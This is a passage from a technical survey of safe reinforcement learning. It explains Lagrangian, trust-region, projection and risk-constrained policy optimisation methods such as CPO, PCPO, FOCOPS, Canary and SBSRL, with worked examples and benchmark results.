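Paternain and colleagues tested their method on a grid with a short route over an unsafe bridge and a detour over a safe one. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap nearly vanished when they computed the exact best policy for each value of the multiplier, and shrank more slowly when they took only one learning step per value. The gap grew when they forced the agent to treat groups of neighbouring squares as one, and with very large groups the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. The theorem therefore depends on the agent being able to tell apart the states that matter.

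The zero-gap guarantee also applies only to one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows only a range for a transition probability and wants a policy that works in the worst case. In this example, the gap is above zero unless the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who prepares a robot for several possible floors may therefore lose the guarantee.

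Even a zero duality gap doesn't make the last policy safe, because the theorem only concerns values. At $\lambda = 1$, always fast, always slow and every mixture of the two give a Lagrangian of 7, so the robot has no reason to choose the one mixture that uses the limit exactly. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues likewise bounds the dual value after a number of updates. With $\eta = 0.025$, that value is 7.075 at $\lambda = 0.975$, about 1% from the optimum, but the policy at that multiplier has a cost of four times the limit.

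Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the hallway between them. Tossing a coin at every step is optimal. It is impossible to train the agent to do this with fixed weights on the three places, because any weights either favour some places over others or leave every policy tied. They conclude that dual methods do not in general converge to an optimal policy, even though the problem has no duality gap.

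### Making the price steadier

PPO changes its policy gradually, so a real robot doesn't jump between extremes as the one at the junction does. Its cost can still swing because the multiplier $\lambda$ lags behind. The usual update adds up past excesses, so $\lambda$ keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit. By then $\lambda$ is at its highest, so the cost keeps falling to well below the limit. As $\lambda$ declines, reward starts to dominate and the robot drifts back into the hazards.

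Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. A controller that responds only to accumulated error tends to overshoot, and engineers commonly add a term for the present error and one for its rate of change. The result is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. With $e_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the excess in cycle $k$, the price becomes

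$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\max(0,\, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))\big),$$

where $I_k$ is the running total of excesses, never allowed below 0. The $K_P$ term raises the price as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost drops. The $K_D$ term raises it whenever the cost is climbing, even from below the limit. With both set to zero, what remains is essentially the ordinary update.

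Stooke and colleagues reported that PID control achieved the best results in Safety Gym at the time and was less sensitive to settings. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, found no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues tested both across eight tasks with two limits each. By their averages, the ordinary update kept to the limit in 12 of the 16 cases and the PID version in 9. But they used only one PID configuration and set $K_D$ to zero, so they did not test the term meant to anticipate violations.

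*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) takes this approach further with a controller that estimates the combined effect of everything that disturbs the cost, including the changing policy, and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID updates are both special cases of this method. The evidence so far comes only from simulation.

No controller of this type can fix the junction, because at every value of $\lambda$ a robot that fully optimises its policy either always goes fast or always goes slow. Damping helps with swings caused by delay, but not with swings that arise because the two policies score equally at the $\lambda$ where the robot switches between them.

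Aiming below the limit doesn't solve that problem either. Bai and colleagues tighten the constraint slightly and prove that, averaged over training iterations, violations can fall to zero while the reward approaches the optimum, up to an error from the limited policy class. If the robot at the junction aims for a cost of 0.5 instead of 1, it uses the all-fast policy once in eight updates instead of once in four, but that policy still has a cost of 4.

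In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) leave the multiplier alone and correct the policy. When the cost critic predicts that an action would exceed the limit, their method samples nearby actions, picks one with a lower predicted cost, and trains the policy towards it. The correction stops once the critic predicts that the action is safe, and resumes if the policy drifts over the limit again. They report fewer violations and smaller swings with competitive reward. The method relies heavily on the cost critic, whose errors they try to offset by subtracting an estimate of its average bias, but a single correction for all states can't fix a critic that underestimates the cost of one particular kind of hazard.

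### Getting a policy that can be deployed

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the cycle but have it happen during deployment. They train one policy $\pi(a|s,\lambda)$ that takes the multiplier as an extra input, sampling many values of $\lambda$ so that the policy learns the best response to each. The deployed agent then keeps updating $\lambda$ from the costs it incurs. At the junction, the robot learns to go fast when $\lambda$ is below 1 and slow otherwise. After a short start-up period, it repeats a pattern of one fast trip and three slow ones.

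They prove that this meets the limit on long-run average cost with probability 1, and that the average reward comes within a margin proportional to $\eta$ of the optimum. The conditions include a strictly feasible policy and cost measurements that are accurate on average. The guarantee covers only the long run. When $\lambda$ starts at 0, the robot's first two trips are both fast, at four times the limit.

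Continuing to update $\lambda$ after deployment can also correct for some changes in the environment. Suppose that the fast route now costs 8 instead of 4, and nobody retrains the robot. A policy fixed at one fast trip in four would average a cost of 2, twice the limit. A robot that still updates $\lambda$ adds 1.75 after each fast trip and subtracts 0.25 after each slow one, so it settles at one fast trip in eight and an average cost of 1. This works only if the robot can measure its costs after deployment and still has a route that keeps it within the limit. If the slow route now costs 2, $\lambda$ rises indefinitely and the robot stays over the limit.

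*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates a multiplier at deployment, for an agent that adapts from its recent history without retraining. The method still needs tuning, because its designers had to cap the multiplier separately in each environment. They chose the largest tested value that kept the average return above 75% of the return with the multiplier at zero. The caps ranged from 1 in a simple grid world to 30 in two robot tasks.

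*Last-iterate* methods aim for a final policy that is itself close to optimal. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), Ding, Wei and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a small quadratic term to the multiplier's. The bonus breaks the tie between policies. If the robot at the junction receives a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice, a standard measure of randomness, its probability of going fast is

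$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4 - 4\lambda)}},$$

which falls smoothly as the price rises. The same update with $\eta = 0.25$ now brings $\lambda$ close to 1.27 within five steps, and the policy there takes the fast route a quarter of the time. With a bonus a third as large, the swings return. In larger problems the bonus also encourages randomness in states where it serves no purpose, so a designer has to keep it small enough not to distort the policy and large enough to stop the cycle.

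Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace the learned price with a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit. For a policy safely under the limit, it is

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\log\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big),$$

where a larger $\tau$ makes the penalty start later and rise more sharply. Very close to the limit and beyond it, the penalty continues as a straight line with slope $\tau$, because the logarithm would otherwise go to infinity. They add a bonus for exploring near the boundary.

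The barrier on its own produces a mixed policy at the junction. With $\tau = 10$, the robot takes the fast route 22.5% of the time, which gives a cost of 0.9 and a reward of 6.9. It stays slightly under the limit and gives up 0.1 of reward, the largest loss that Yang and colleagues' bound allows for one constraint without the exploration bonus. They motivate the barrier by claiming that a Lagrangian method applies no penalty until the policy breaks the limit. That is true when the multiplier is zero, but a positive $\lambda$ penalises every unit of cost, on either side of the limit.

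In four tasks where simulated robots run under a speed limit, the average cost of Yang and colleagues' method was below the cost limit in all four. A Lagrangian version of TRPO, an algorithm closely related to PPO, exceeded the cost limit in three. An older log-barrier method also exceeded it in three, so a barrier alone doesn't explain the improvement. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with PID control, which targets the same overshoot.

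### How much the choice of multiplier matters

Spoor and colleagues carried out 2,480 training runs to measure the effect of $\lambda$. For each of eight tasks, they trained with 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each value, and plotted reward against cost. They scaled the two gradients so that reward and cost had equal influence at $\lambda = 1$, which makes values of $\lambda$ comparable between tasks. The best value still differed between tasks and between cost limits.

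The slope of each curve shows how much more reward a slightly looser limit allows. When a robot had to circle inside a narrow strip, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat afterwards. A one-legged hopping robot's curve was steep, then flatter, then steep again. In a task like the wheeled robot's, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased the average reward under the ordinary update from 6.6 to 22.8. A method can therefore look good or bad depending on which limit the experimenter picks. Neither update rule was consistently better. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits, from both steep and flat parts of the curve.

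Choosing the multiplier in hindsight did not reliably bring the cost to the limit. The study used the 250 fixed-multiplier runs on each task to choose the best multiplier for each limit, then trained with it again. The average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of 16 cases, and in the circling task it was only 4.75 when the limit was 25. The study attributes some of these misses to smoothing in the curves. Results also varied widely between seeds, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual policies that break it. The experiments mainly used PPO, and early results with another algorithm gave differently shaped curves.

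OmniSafe's documentation gives similar advice about the learned multiplier. A high initial value or a large step size can leave the agent with little reward, while low values can lead to constraint violations. The designer doesn't have to set the multiplier directly, but still has to choose its initial value and step size.

### Safe RLHF

The same method can be used to fine-tune language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's preferences between answers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They fine-tuned a language model to maximise the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, raising $\lambda$ when the average predicted cost of its answers exceeded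 the limit and lowering it otherwise. They reported gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), by Peng, Guo and colleagues, points out that because the limit applies to an average over prompts, overcautious answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. They instead penalised violations on each prompt separately, and reported safer models in their experiments.

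## Restricting each policy update: trust regions, projection and switching

A Lagrangian method such as PPO-Lagrangian detects that a policy exceeds the cost limit only after the robot has run it. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates the cost of each new policy before it is run and searches for the best one predicted to stay within the limit. They proved a bound on how far the new policy can exceed the limit. The bound is too loose to be useful at ordinary settings, but many later algorithms build on CPO.

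### Predicting the cost of a policy the robot has not run

The robot has data only from its current policy, $\pi_k$. For any other policy $\pi'$, the change in expected cost is exactly

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ gives the share of discounted time that $\pi'$ spends in each state. The robot can't sample from $d^{\pi'}$ without running $\pi'$, so CPO uses the old policy's visits, $d^{\pi_k}$, instead.

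In the linear-programming example, a robot's expected number of hazard crossings was $pq$, where $p$ is the probability of turning left and $q$ is the probability of then crossing the hazard. Suppose an update raises both probabilities from 0.1 to 0.2. Expected crossings rise from 0.01 to 0.04, but CPO predicts 0.03. It estimates the effect of each change with the other probability held at 0.1, so it misses the additional 0.01 that comes from making both changes together.

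Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost exceeds the prediction by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_k)[s]\big].$$

Here $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that the update moves from some actions to others. The factor $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. CPO limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi'/\pi_k)$ over the new policy's actions. This also limits the total variation distance, by the standard inequality $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$.

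### One update of CPO

CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to a predicted cost of at most $d$ and an average KL divergence from the old policy of at most $\delta$. The policies within $\delta$ form the *trust region*. Solving this directly for a neural network is impractical, so CPO approximates it near the current parameters $\theta_k$:

$$\max_\theta \; g^T(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^T(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^T H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta.$$

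The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of predicted reward and cost, $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds the limit, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction.

This problem may have thousands of unknowns, but its dual has only two: a multiplier $\lambda$ for the cost limit and a multiplier $\beta$ for the trust region. With a single cost, a formula gives both, and the proposed parameters are

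$$\theta = \theta_k + \frac{1}{\beta}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b).$$

The matrix $H$ has one row for every network parameter, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate products with $H^{-1}$ iteratively instead of inverting $H$.

The approximations can make the proposed step too long. CPO therefore runs a *backtracking line search*, which recomputes the predicted cost and the KL divergence from the recorded data and shortens the step until both are within their limits. The search still relies on the states the old policy visited, so it cannot detect the kind of error in the $pq$ example.

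Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the approximate cost limit. CPO then ignores reward, takes the longest step the trust region allows in the direction that reduces cost fastest, and runs another line search.

At the junction where the fast route costs 4 and the limit is 1, CPO can adjust the probability $p$ of going fast directly. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a start at $p = 0.1$, the trust region lets $p$ rise to 0.142, 0.192 and 0.248 in the first three updates. The multiplier $\lambda$ is 0 in each, because the cost limit doesn't yet restrict the policy. In the fourth update, the cost limit stops $p$ at 0.25 and $\lambda$ is 1, the same value as in the linear program. The policy then stays at the optimal mixture instead of cycling.

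If the robot starts at $p = 0.5$, its expected cost is 2, and the trust region contains no feasible policy. Three recovery steps lower the cost to 1.72, 1.44 and 1.17, and an ordinary update then reaches the limit. By then the robot has run four policies that exceed the limit.

Calculating $\lambda$ again at each update also avoids the lag of a learned multiplier. In Achiam and colleagues' Ant-Circle task, a Lagrangian version roughly met the cost limit until about iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could increase.

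Their implementation also included safety margins that were not part of the theory. In most tasks, the cost included a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which penalised the robot for approaching danger. They found that one setting of the cost-advantage estimator made the more complex robots take unsafe steps, so they chose a better value by trial and error.

### What the bound is worth

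Combining the error bound with the KL limit gives the guarantee for an ordinary CPO update:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$. This value of $\epsilon_C$ is not extreme: in the worst state, the new policy changes the expected future cost by a tenth of a hazard step. The allowed excess is

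$$\frac{0.1414 \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.0001} \approx 140.$$

If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the discounted total is at most 100, so a robot that sits in a hazard forever would satisfy the guarantee. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$ in their experiments. With those values and the same $\epsilon_C$, the allowed excess is about 563, while the highest possible total is 200.

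Most of this comes from dividing by the square of $1-\gamma$, which contributes two factors of 100. One accounts for error adding up over the remaining steps, and the other for small changes in behaviour that carry the robot further from the states it used to visit. At these settings, the proof allows the old and new distributions of state visits to differ by 14, although the largest possible difference is 2. Replacing 14 with 2 cuts the allowed excess to 20, which no longer depends on $\delta$ but is still large next to a limit of 5 or 10.

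Reducing the original excess to a single hazard step would require a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-7}$, which would make each update about 140 times shorter. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is, but its steps might be too small when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so they replaced it with CPO.

The guarantee also assumes exact advantages and an exact solution to the constrained update, and it does not cover recovery steps. Under the guarantee, the excess cannot build up over successive ordinary updates, because each update starts from a new estimate of the current cost and targets $d$ again.

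That repeated correction probably explains CPO's practical behaviour better than the bound does. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, the cost moved almost directly to the limit and stayed near it, most closely in the two tasks with a point-like robot. A small $\delta$ is useful because it limits how much the policy can change before the next measurement. But the evidence that this keeps costs low is experimental, and the theorem would allow far worse results.

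### Improving reward first and projecting afterwards

CPO can need several recovery steps after a bad update. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO, which handles reward and cost in separate steps. It first takes a trust-region step based only on reward. It then projects the result, meaning that it moves to the closest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit.

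PCPO's projection can be any length. At the junction with $p = 0.5$, PCPO raises $p$ to 0.571 and then projects it down to 0.25, so it needs one update where CPO needed four. This works because cost at the junction is exactly proportional to $p$. In a larger problem, a long projection relies on a linear prediction far from the policy the robot used to collect its data.

The PCPO bounds reflect this risk. If the current policy is feasible, the allowed excess is the same as for CPO. If it exceeds the limit by $c$, the bound replaces $\delta$ with

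$$\delta + \frac{c^2}{2\,b^T H^{-1} b}.$$

In the junction example this raises 0.01 to 0.135 and makes the allowed excess 3.7 times larger for the same $\epsilon_C$.

"Closest" can refer to the network's parameters or to its action probabilities, and the two versions can converge to different policies. The bounds apply only to projection by KL divergence. Yang and colleagues' printed formula for the projection omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front of the cost advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$, copying it literally would make every predicted change in cost 100 times too small. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) includes the factor when it describes PCPO. Its own algorithm, CUP, combines projection with tighter bounds on the effect of an update.

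Yang and colleagues reported that PCPO had 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods, averaged over four control tasks. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* notes, however, that PCPO did not consistently outperform CPO in those results.

### Solving for the policy before fitting the network

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* introduced its own algorithm, FOCOPS, to avoid two of CPO's sources of error: the approximations near $\theta_k$ and the approximate inversion of $H$. It first ignores the network and asks which policy would be best if any action probabilities were possible. When the current policy is feasible, the answer is

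$$\pi^*(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

The numerator is the mixed advantage from PPO-Lagrangian, which was −0.5 for driving straight past a hazard at $\lambda = 0.5$. With $\beta = 1$, FOCOPS multiplies the probability of that action by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

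FOCOPS then trains the network to match $\pi^*$ using ordinary gradients, which makes the algorithm much simpler to program. It skips any sampled state where the network has already moved more than $\delta$ from the old policy.

Each update has its own best $\lambda$ and $\beta$ in theory, but finding them requires sums or integrals over all possible actions. Instead, the designer searches for a fixed $\beta$, and FOCOPS adjusts $\lambda$ according to how far the measured cost is above or below the limit. This is essentially the PPO-Lagrangian update, so $\lambda$ can lag here too. FOCOPS has the same worst-case cost bound as CPO, but the bound applies to the ideal policy $\pi^*$. The network only approximates $\pi^*$, and the $\lambda$ used in practice may differ from the one the bound assumes.

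### Switching between reward and cost

CRPO, from 2021, has no multiplier. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe it as improving reward while the policy satisfies the constraint and reducing cost otherwise. Suppose each update at the junction changes $p$ by 0.1, starting from 0.2. The cost is 0.8, so CRPO raises $p$ to 0.3. The cost is then 1.2, so CRPO lowers $p$ to 0.2 again. Half of the policies exceed the limit, but only by 20%, and shorter steps would reduce the excess.

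CPO calculates a Lagrange multiplier in every update, and FOCOPS carries one over from each update to the next. Moghimi and Ávila Pires nevertheless group both with PCPO and CRPO as methods that do not introduce Lagrange multipliers, a description that does fit CRPO.

C-TRPO (2025) builds the constraint into its measure of distance between policies. *CSPO* (2026) explains that this makes updates more cautious near the cost limit. If a policy still exceeds the limit, C-TRPO reduces cost within an ordinary trust region, much as CPO does.

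### Limiting the bad episodes as well as the average

These algorithms reach the limit in different ways, but the limit applies to average cost, so single episodes can go far over it. Two methods from 2026 restrict such episodes directly.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds $d$ to some small $\alpha$, which is a *value-at-risk* constraint. One way to enforce it is to run CPO with a cost of 1 for each episode that exceeds $d$ and 0 for the others, but the estimates are noisy. If $\alpha$ is 2%, only about two episodes in a hundred contain any information about the constraint. Conditional value at risk, which *TRC* (2023) had already combined with a trust region, has a similar weakness because its estimate also depends on the few worst episodes.

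Their method, Canary, uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost over all episodes. Cantelli's inequality gives the highest possible probability of a large total for any distribution with those two values. It guarantees the value-at-risk constraint if

$$d - \mu \;\ge\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1}.$$

For $\alpha = 2\%$, the mean must be seven standard deviations below the limit. If total cost followed a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

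This test distinguishes policies that a limit on the mean could not. The clipping policy incurs 4 hazard steps in every episode, so its standard deviation is 0 and it passes with a limit of 5. The stalling policy has the same mean but a standard deviation of 12. With $\alpha = 5\%$, it fails because its mean would have to be 52 below the limit and is only 1 below. Canary can also reject policies that the value-at-risk constraint allows. The rare long stall exceeds the limit in only 4% of its episodes, but it fails because its mean is 8.

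To reuse CPO's machinery, Canary has to write the squared total cost as a sum over steps. If the robot has incurred a cost of $y_t$ so far and now incurs $c_t$, the square grows by

$$(y_t + c_t)^2 - y_t^2 = c_t^2 + 2y_t c_t.$$

A hazard step therefore adds more to the squared total when the episode's accumulated cost is already high. Canary has to add $y_t$ to the state for this to work. It also has two recovery steps. One reduces the mean when it is too high, and the other tries to restore the Cantelli condition when only that condition fails.

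Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with $\alpha = 2\%$ and 30 random seeds per task. A simulated ant had to run on a limited battery, a point-like robot had to reach goals among hazards, and an agent had to cross a small grid with icy squares. The comparison below includes CPO with the 0-or-1 cost per episode and a version of CPO that limits conditional value at risk (CVaR). The figures are averages over the second half of training.

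| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Seeds that met the 2% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR version | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Goals | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR version | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR version | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

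Canary had the fewest bad episodes in all three tasks but gave up reward each time. In the goal task, the CVaR version met the target on as many seeds as Canary. Tangri and Calliess call Canary the only method that reliably satisfies the constraint everywhere, but it missed the target on about one seed in eight in two of the three tasks.

The experiments do support its caution about the shape of the distribution. For the ant, a normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation would put the probability of exceeding the limit at about one in a billion, but the observed rate was about two million times higher. Canary's main weakness is sparse cost, because its estimates of the mean and variance also become noisy when most episodes incur no cost.

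Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the expected excess above a budget $b$ instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \text{total cost} - b)\big] \le 0.$$

Low-cost episodes cannot offset high-cost ones, because every total below $b$ counts as zero. With $b = 5$, the average excess is 0 for the clipping policy and 3.5 for the stalling policy. Taken literally, the constraint forbids any episode with a total above $b$, so the algorithm allows a small tolerance.

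The UCP algorithm learns a multiplier, as a Lagrangian method does, and needs no trust region. Its critic estimates the whole distribution of future reward and cost, because an average does not show how much of the cost distribution lies above the budget. The policy also takes as input the initial budget combined with the cost incurred so far, so it can drive more carefully if early costs are high.

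UCP was tested on a simulated car that has to reach goals among hazards, with a cost budget of 25. It exceeded the budget in 9.4% of episodes, compared with 36.4% for an otherwise identical version that limits the mean cost. In the episodes that exceeded the budget, the average cost was 31.4 for UCP and 46.0 for the other version. Average reward was almost the same, at 33.3 for UCP and 34.0 for the other version.

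UCP compares less favourably with a version that limits the mean cost and whose policy does not take the budget or the cost so far as inputs. That version exceeded the budget in 29.2% of episodes, but its average cost was 19.2 and its reward was 36.7. It beats UCP in this task under the usual benchmark rule, which ranks methods by reward once their mean cost is below 25. A designer who cares about individual bad episodes would still prefer UCP. Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantees for the full algorithm.

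### Staying safe while learning

When a robot trains in a simulator, it can break the limit thousands of times without harming anything, so only its final policy has to be safe, but when it learns in a real warehouse, every policy it tries has to be safe. CPO aims to keep every policy safe, but its guarantee is too weak to ensure this. In the junction example that started at $p = 0.5$, the first policy was already over the limit.

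*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy used in every training episode to have an expected cost of at most $d$, though an individual episode can still exceed $d$ by chance. Its algorithm, SBSRL, learns a model of how the robot and its surroundings move and tests each policy in that model before using it.

A learned model can be wrong, so SBSRL draws many versions that are plausible given the designer's prior knowledge. It accepts a policy only if the policy stays below a slightly tightened limit in every version. If at least one version is close enough to reality, the policy is safe in reality too. As the robot collects data, SBSRL corrects each version where it doesn't match the data, and can accept more policies.

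The algorithm also has to explore, because a robot that repeats a familiar route learns nothing new. SBSRL requires each policy to visit places where the model is uncertain enough. Once no safe policy can meet this requirement, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training and the final policy satisfy the limit. The proof assumes a known bound on the initial model's error and at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, under every model within that bound. They argue that some knowledge of this kind is necessary, because without it nobody could certify even the first policy.

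In theory, SBSRL can need a very large number of sampled models. Suppose each sampled model has an independent one-in-two chance of being close enough to reality on each number describing the state. With four such numbers, 47 samples are enough for 95% confidence that at least one is close on all of them. With twenty, SBSRL would need about three million. The required closeness also tightens with the square of the episode length, much as the CPO bound worsens with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

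SBSRL may also miss the best policy, because it finds a nearly optimal policy only among those it can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe changes. A better policy may be reachable only through unsafe ones.

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training on five seeds. A version that tested policies only in the average model broke the limit in both tasks, which suggests that testing policies in many plausible models matters.

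The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a pile of tyres, with cost measured as the energy lost in collisions. The car started with a model and a policy learned from recorded drives. It improved its reward while staying within the cost limit in three runs, whereas a version using an average cost estimate had higher costs. The experiment used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the statistical model in the proof, so the formal guarantee does not cover it.

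## What the policy observes, and what the theory assumes it observes

In the methods described so far, the policy $\pi(a|s)$ chooses actions based on the state, but a real robot's policy receives only sensor readings. The theory applies unchanged only if those readings contain everything that helps to predict future reward and cost.

### What the sensors report

Safety Gym robots have motion sensors and a separate simulated lidar, a kind of distance sensor, for each type of object. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* describes the wheeled robot's task in the newer suite. At the first level with hazards, the floor has eight hazards and one vase, which the robot can hit at no cost. Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* lists 12 motion readings for a simple robot called Point, which would make 60 numbers in this task:

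| Sensor | Readings | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | 3 | acceleration |
| Velocimeter | 3 | velocity |
| Gyroscope | 3 | rate of turning |
| Magnetometer | 3 | heading |
| Goal lidar | 16 | nearness of the goal in 16 directions |
| Hazard lidar | 16 | nearness of hazards in 16 directions |
| Vase lidar | 16 | nearness of vases in 16 directions |

How many numbers the policy observes depends on the robot and the task. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports 46 for Point and 56 for the wheeled robot in its Safety Gym experiments.

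The simulator computes the hazard lidar by finding every hazard within 3 units of the robot and setting the reading for the matching direction. One object never hides another, though it could with a real laser. Judging by the sample output, a reading is 0 when nothing is in range and rises towards 1 as an object gets closer. A formula in Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* reverses this scale, which would give an empty direction the same reading as contact.

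The software joins all the readings into one vector in a fixed order. Goal and hazard readings therefore have their own places in the vector, but an ordinary neural network mixes them in its first layer.

### One decision by a classical agent

Suppose the goal is 1.5 units straight ahead and a hazard is 0.6 units away in the same direction. The goal reading for that direction is 0.5 and the hazard reading is 0.8. The policy network takes the whole vector and produces a command between −1 and 1 for each wheel, with some random variation, and this time both wheels drive forward.

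During training, the reward critic and the cost critic take the same vector as input. Suppose the reward critic predicts 3 more units of reward and the cost critic predicts 4 more steps in hazards. The robot then drives forward, earns 3.5 units and spends 6 steps in hazards, so the reward advantage of driving forward is about 0.5 and the cost advantage is about 2. As in the earlier example, PPO-Lagrangian with a multiplier of 0.5 then makes driving forward less likely for this vector.

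That update changes the weights on both the goal and hazard readings, because both influenced the action. It contains no information about which reading signalled the danger, so the robot may misjudge a new floor that combines goals and hazards in unfamiliar ways. After training, the robot keeps only the policy network, so the cost critic does not check its actions.

### Why the theory allows this

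If the observation is the state, two robots with identical readings face the same future, whatever happened earlier. By Altman's result, an optimal policy then needs only the current observation. This holds even though Bellman's principle can fail in a CMDP, because the policy can fix all its trade-offs before the episode begins.

By Altman's theorem, a policy of this form can be optimal in a CMDP when the limit is on the expected total. Sootla and colleagues say this is unclear, since the usual Bellman equation has no obvious constrained counterpart. Their doubt is justified for the stricter limit they study, which applies to every episode.

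The theorem shows that a good policy exists, but not that a network trained on a limited number of floors will find it. It also leaves open whether the network should process all the readings together.

Even in Safety Gym, the observation omits part of the state. The lidar combines two hazards in the same direction into one number. It also shows moving obstacles, called gremlins, without their velocity, so the robot can't tell from one observation whether a gremlin is approaching. Episodes end after 1,000 steps, but the observation doesn't include the time remaining, even though a short cut through a hazard is less useful when there is no time left to reach the goal. The lidar's limited range matters less at the first level with hazards, because the simulator places everything in a 3-by-3 square, so a robot at the centre has every object in range.

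### Cost already incurred

The vector also omits how much cost the robot has incurred so far in the episode. This omission does no harm when the limit is on expected cost. Suppose the robot has to cross a crowded yard before it reaches the junction, where the fast route earns 10 at a cost of 4 and the slow route earns 6 at no cost. By chance, the robot incurs a cost of 2 in the yard in half of all episodes and none in the other half. The limit on the expected total cost is 3.

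| Policy at the junction | Average reward | Average cost | Highest cost in an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast half the time, whatever happened in the yard | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Fast only after a yard crossing without cost | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The averages are the same, as expected from Altman's result. Suppose the designer requires every episode to stay within 5. Of the two policies, only the second qualifies. A robot with no record of what happened in the yard would have to take the slow route every time and earn 6.

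Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", supplies the missing record. It adds one number $z$ to the state, which starts at the limit and falls as the robot incurs cost:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_C}.$$

Here $\gamma_C$ is the discount on cost. Sootla and colleagues set it to 1 in their Sauté RL experiments, so $z$ is the remaining budget. With a discount below 1, the division rescales the budget so that the same update rule works at every step.

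Sauté RL then removes the constraint and changes the reward instead:

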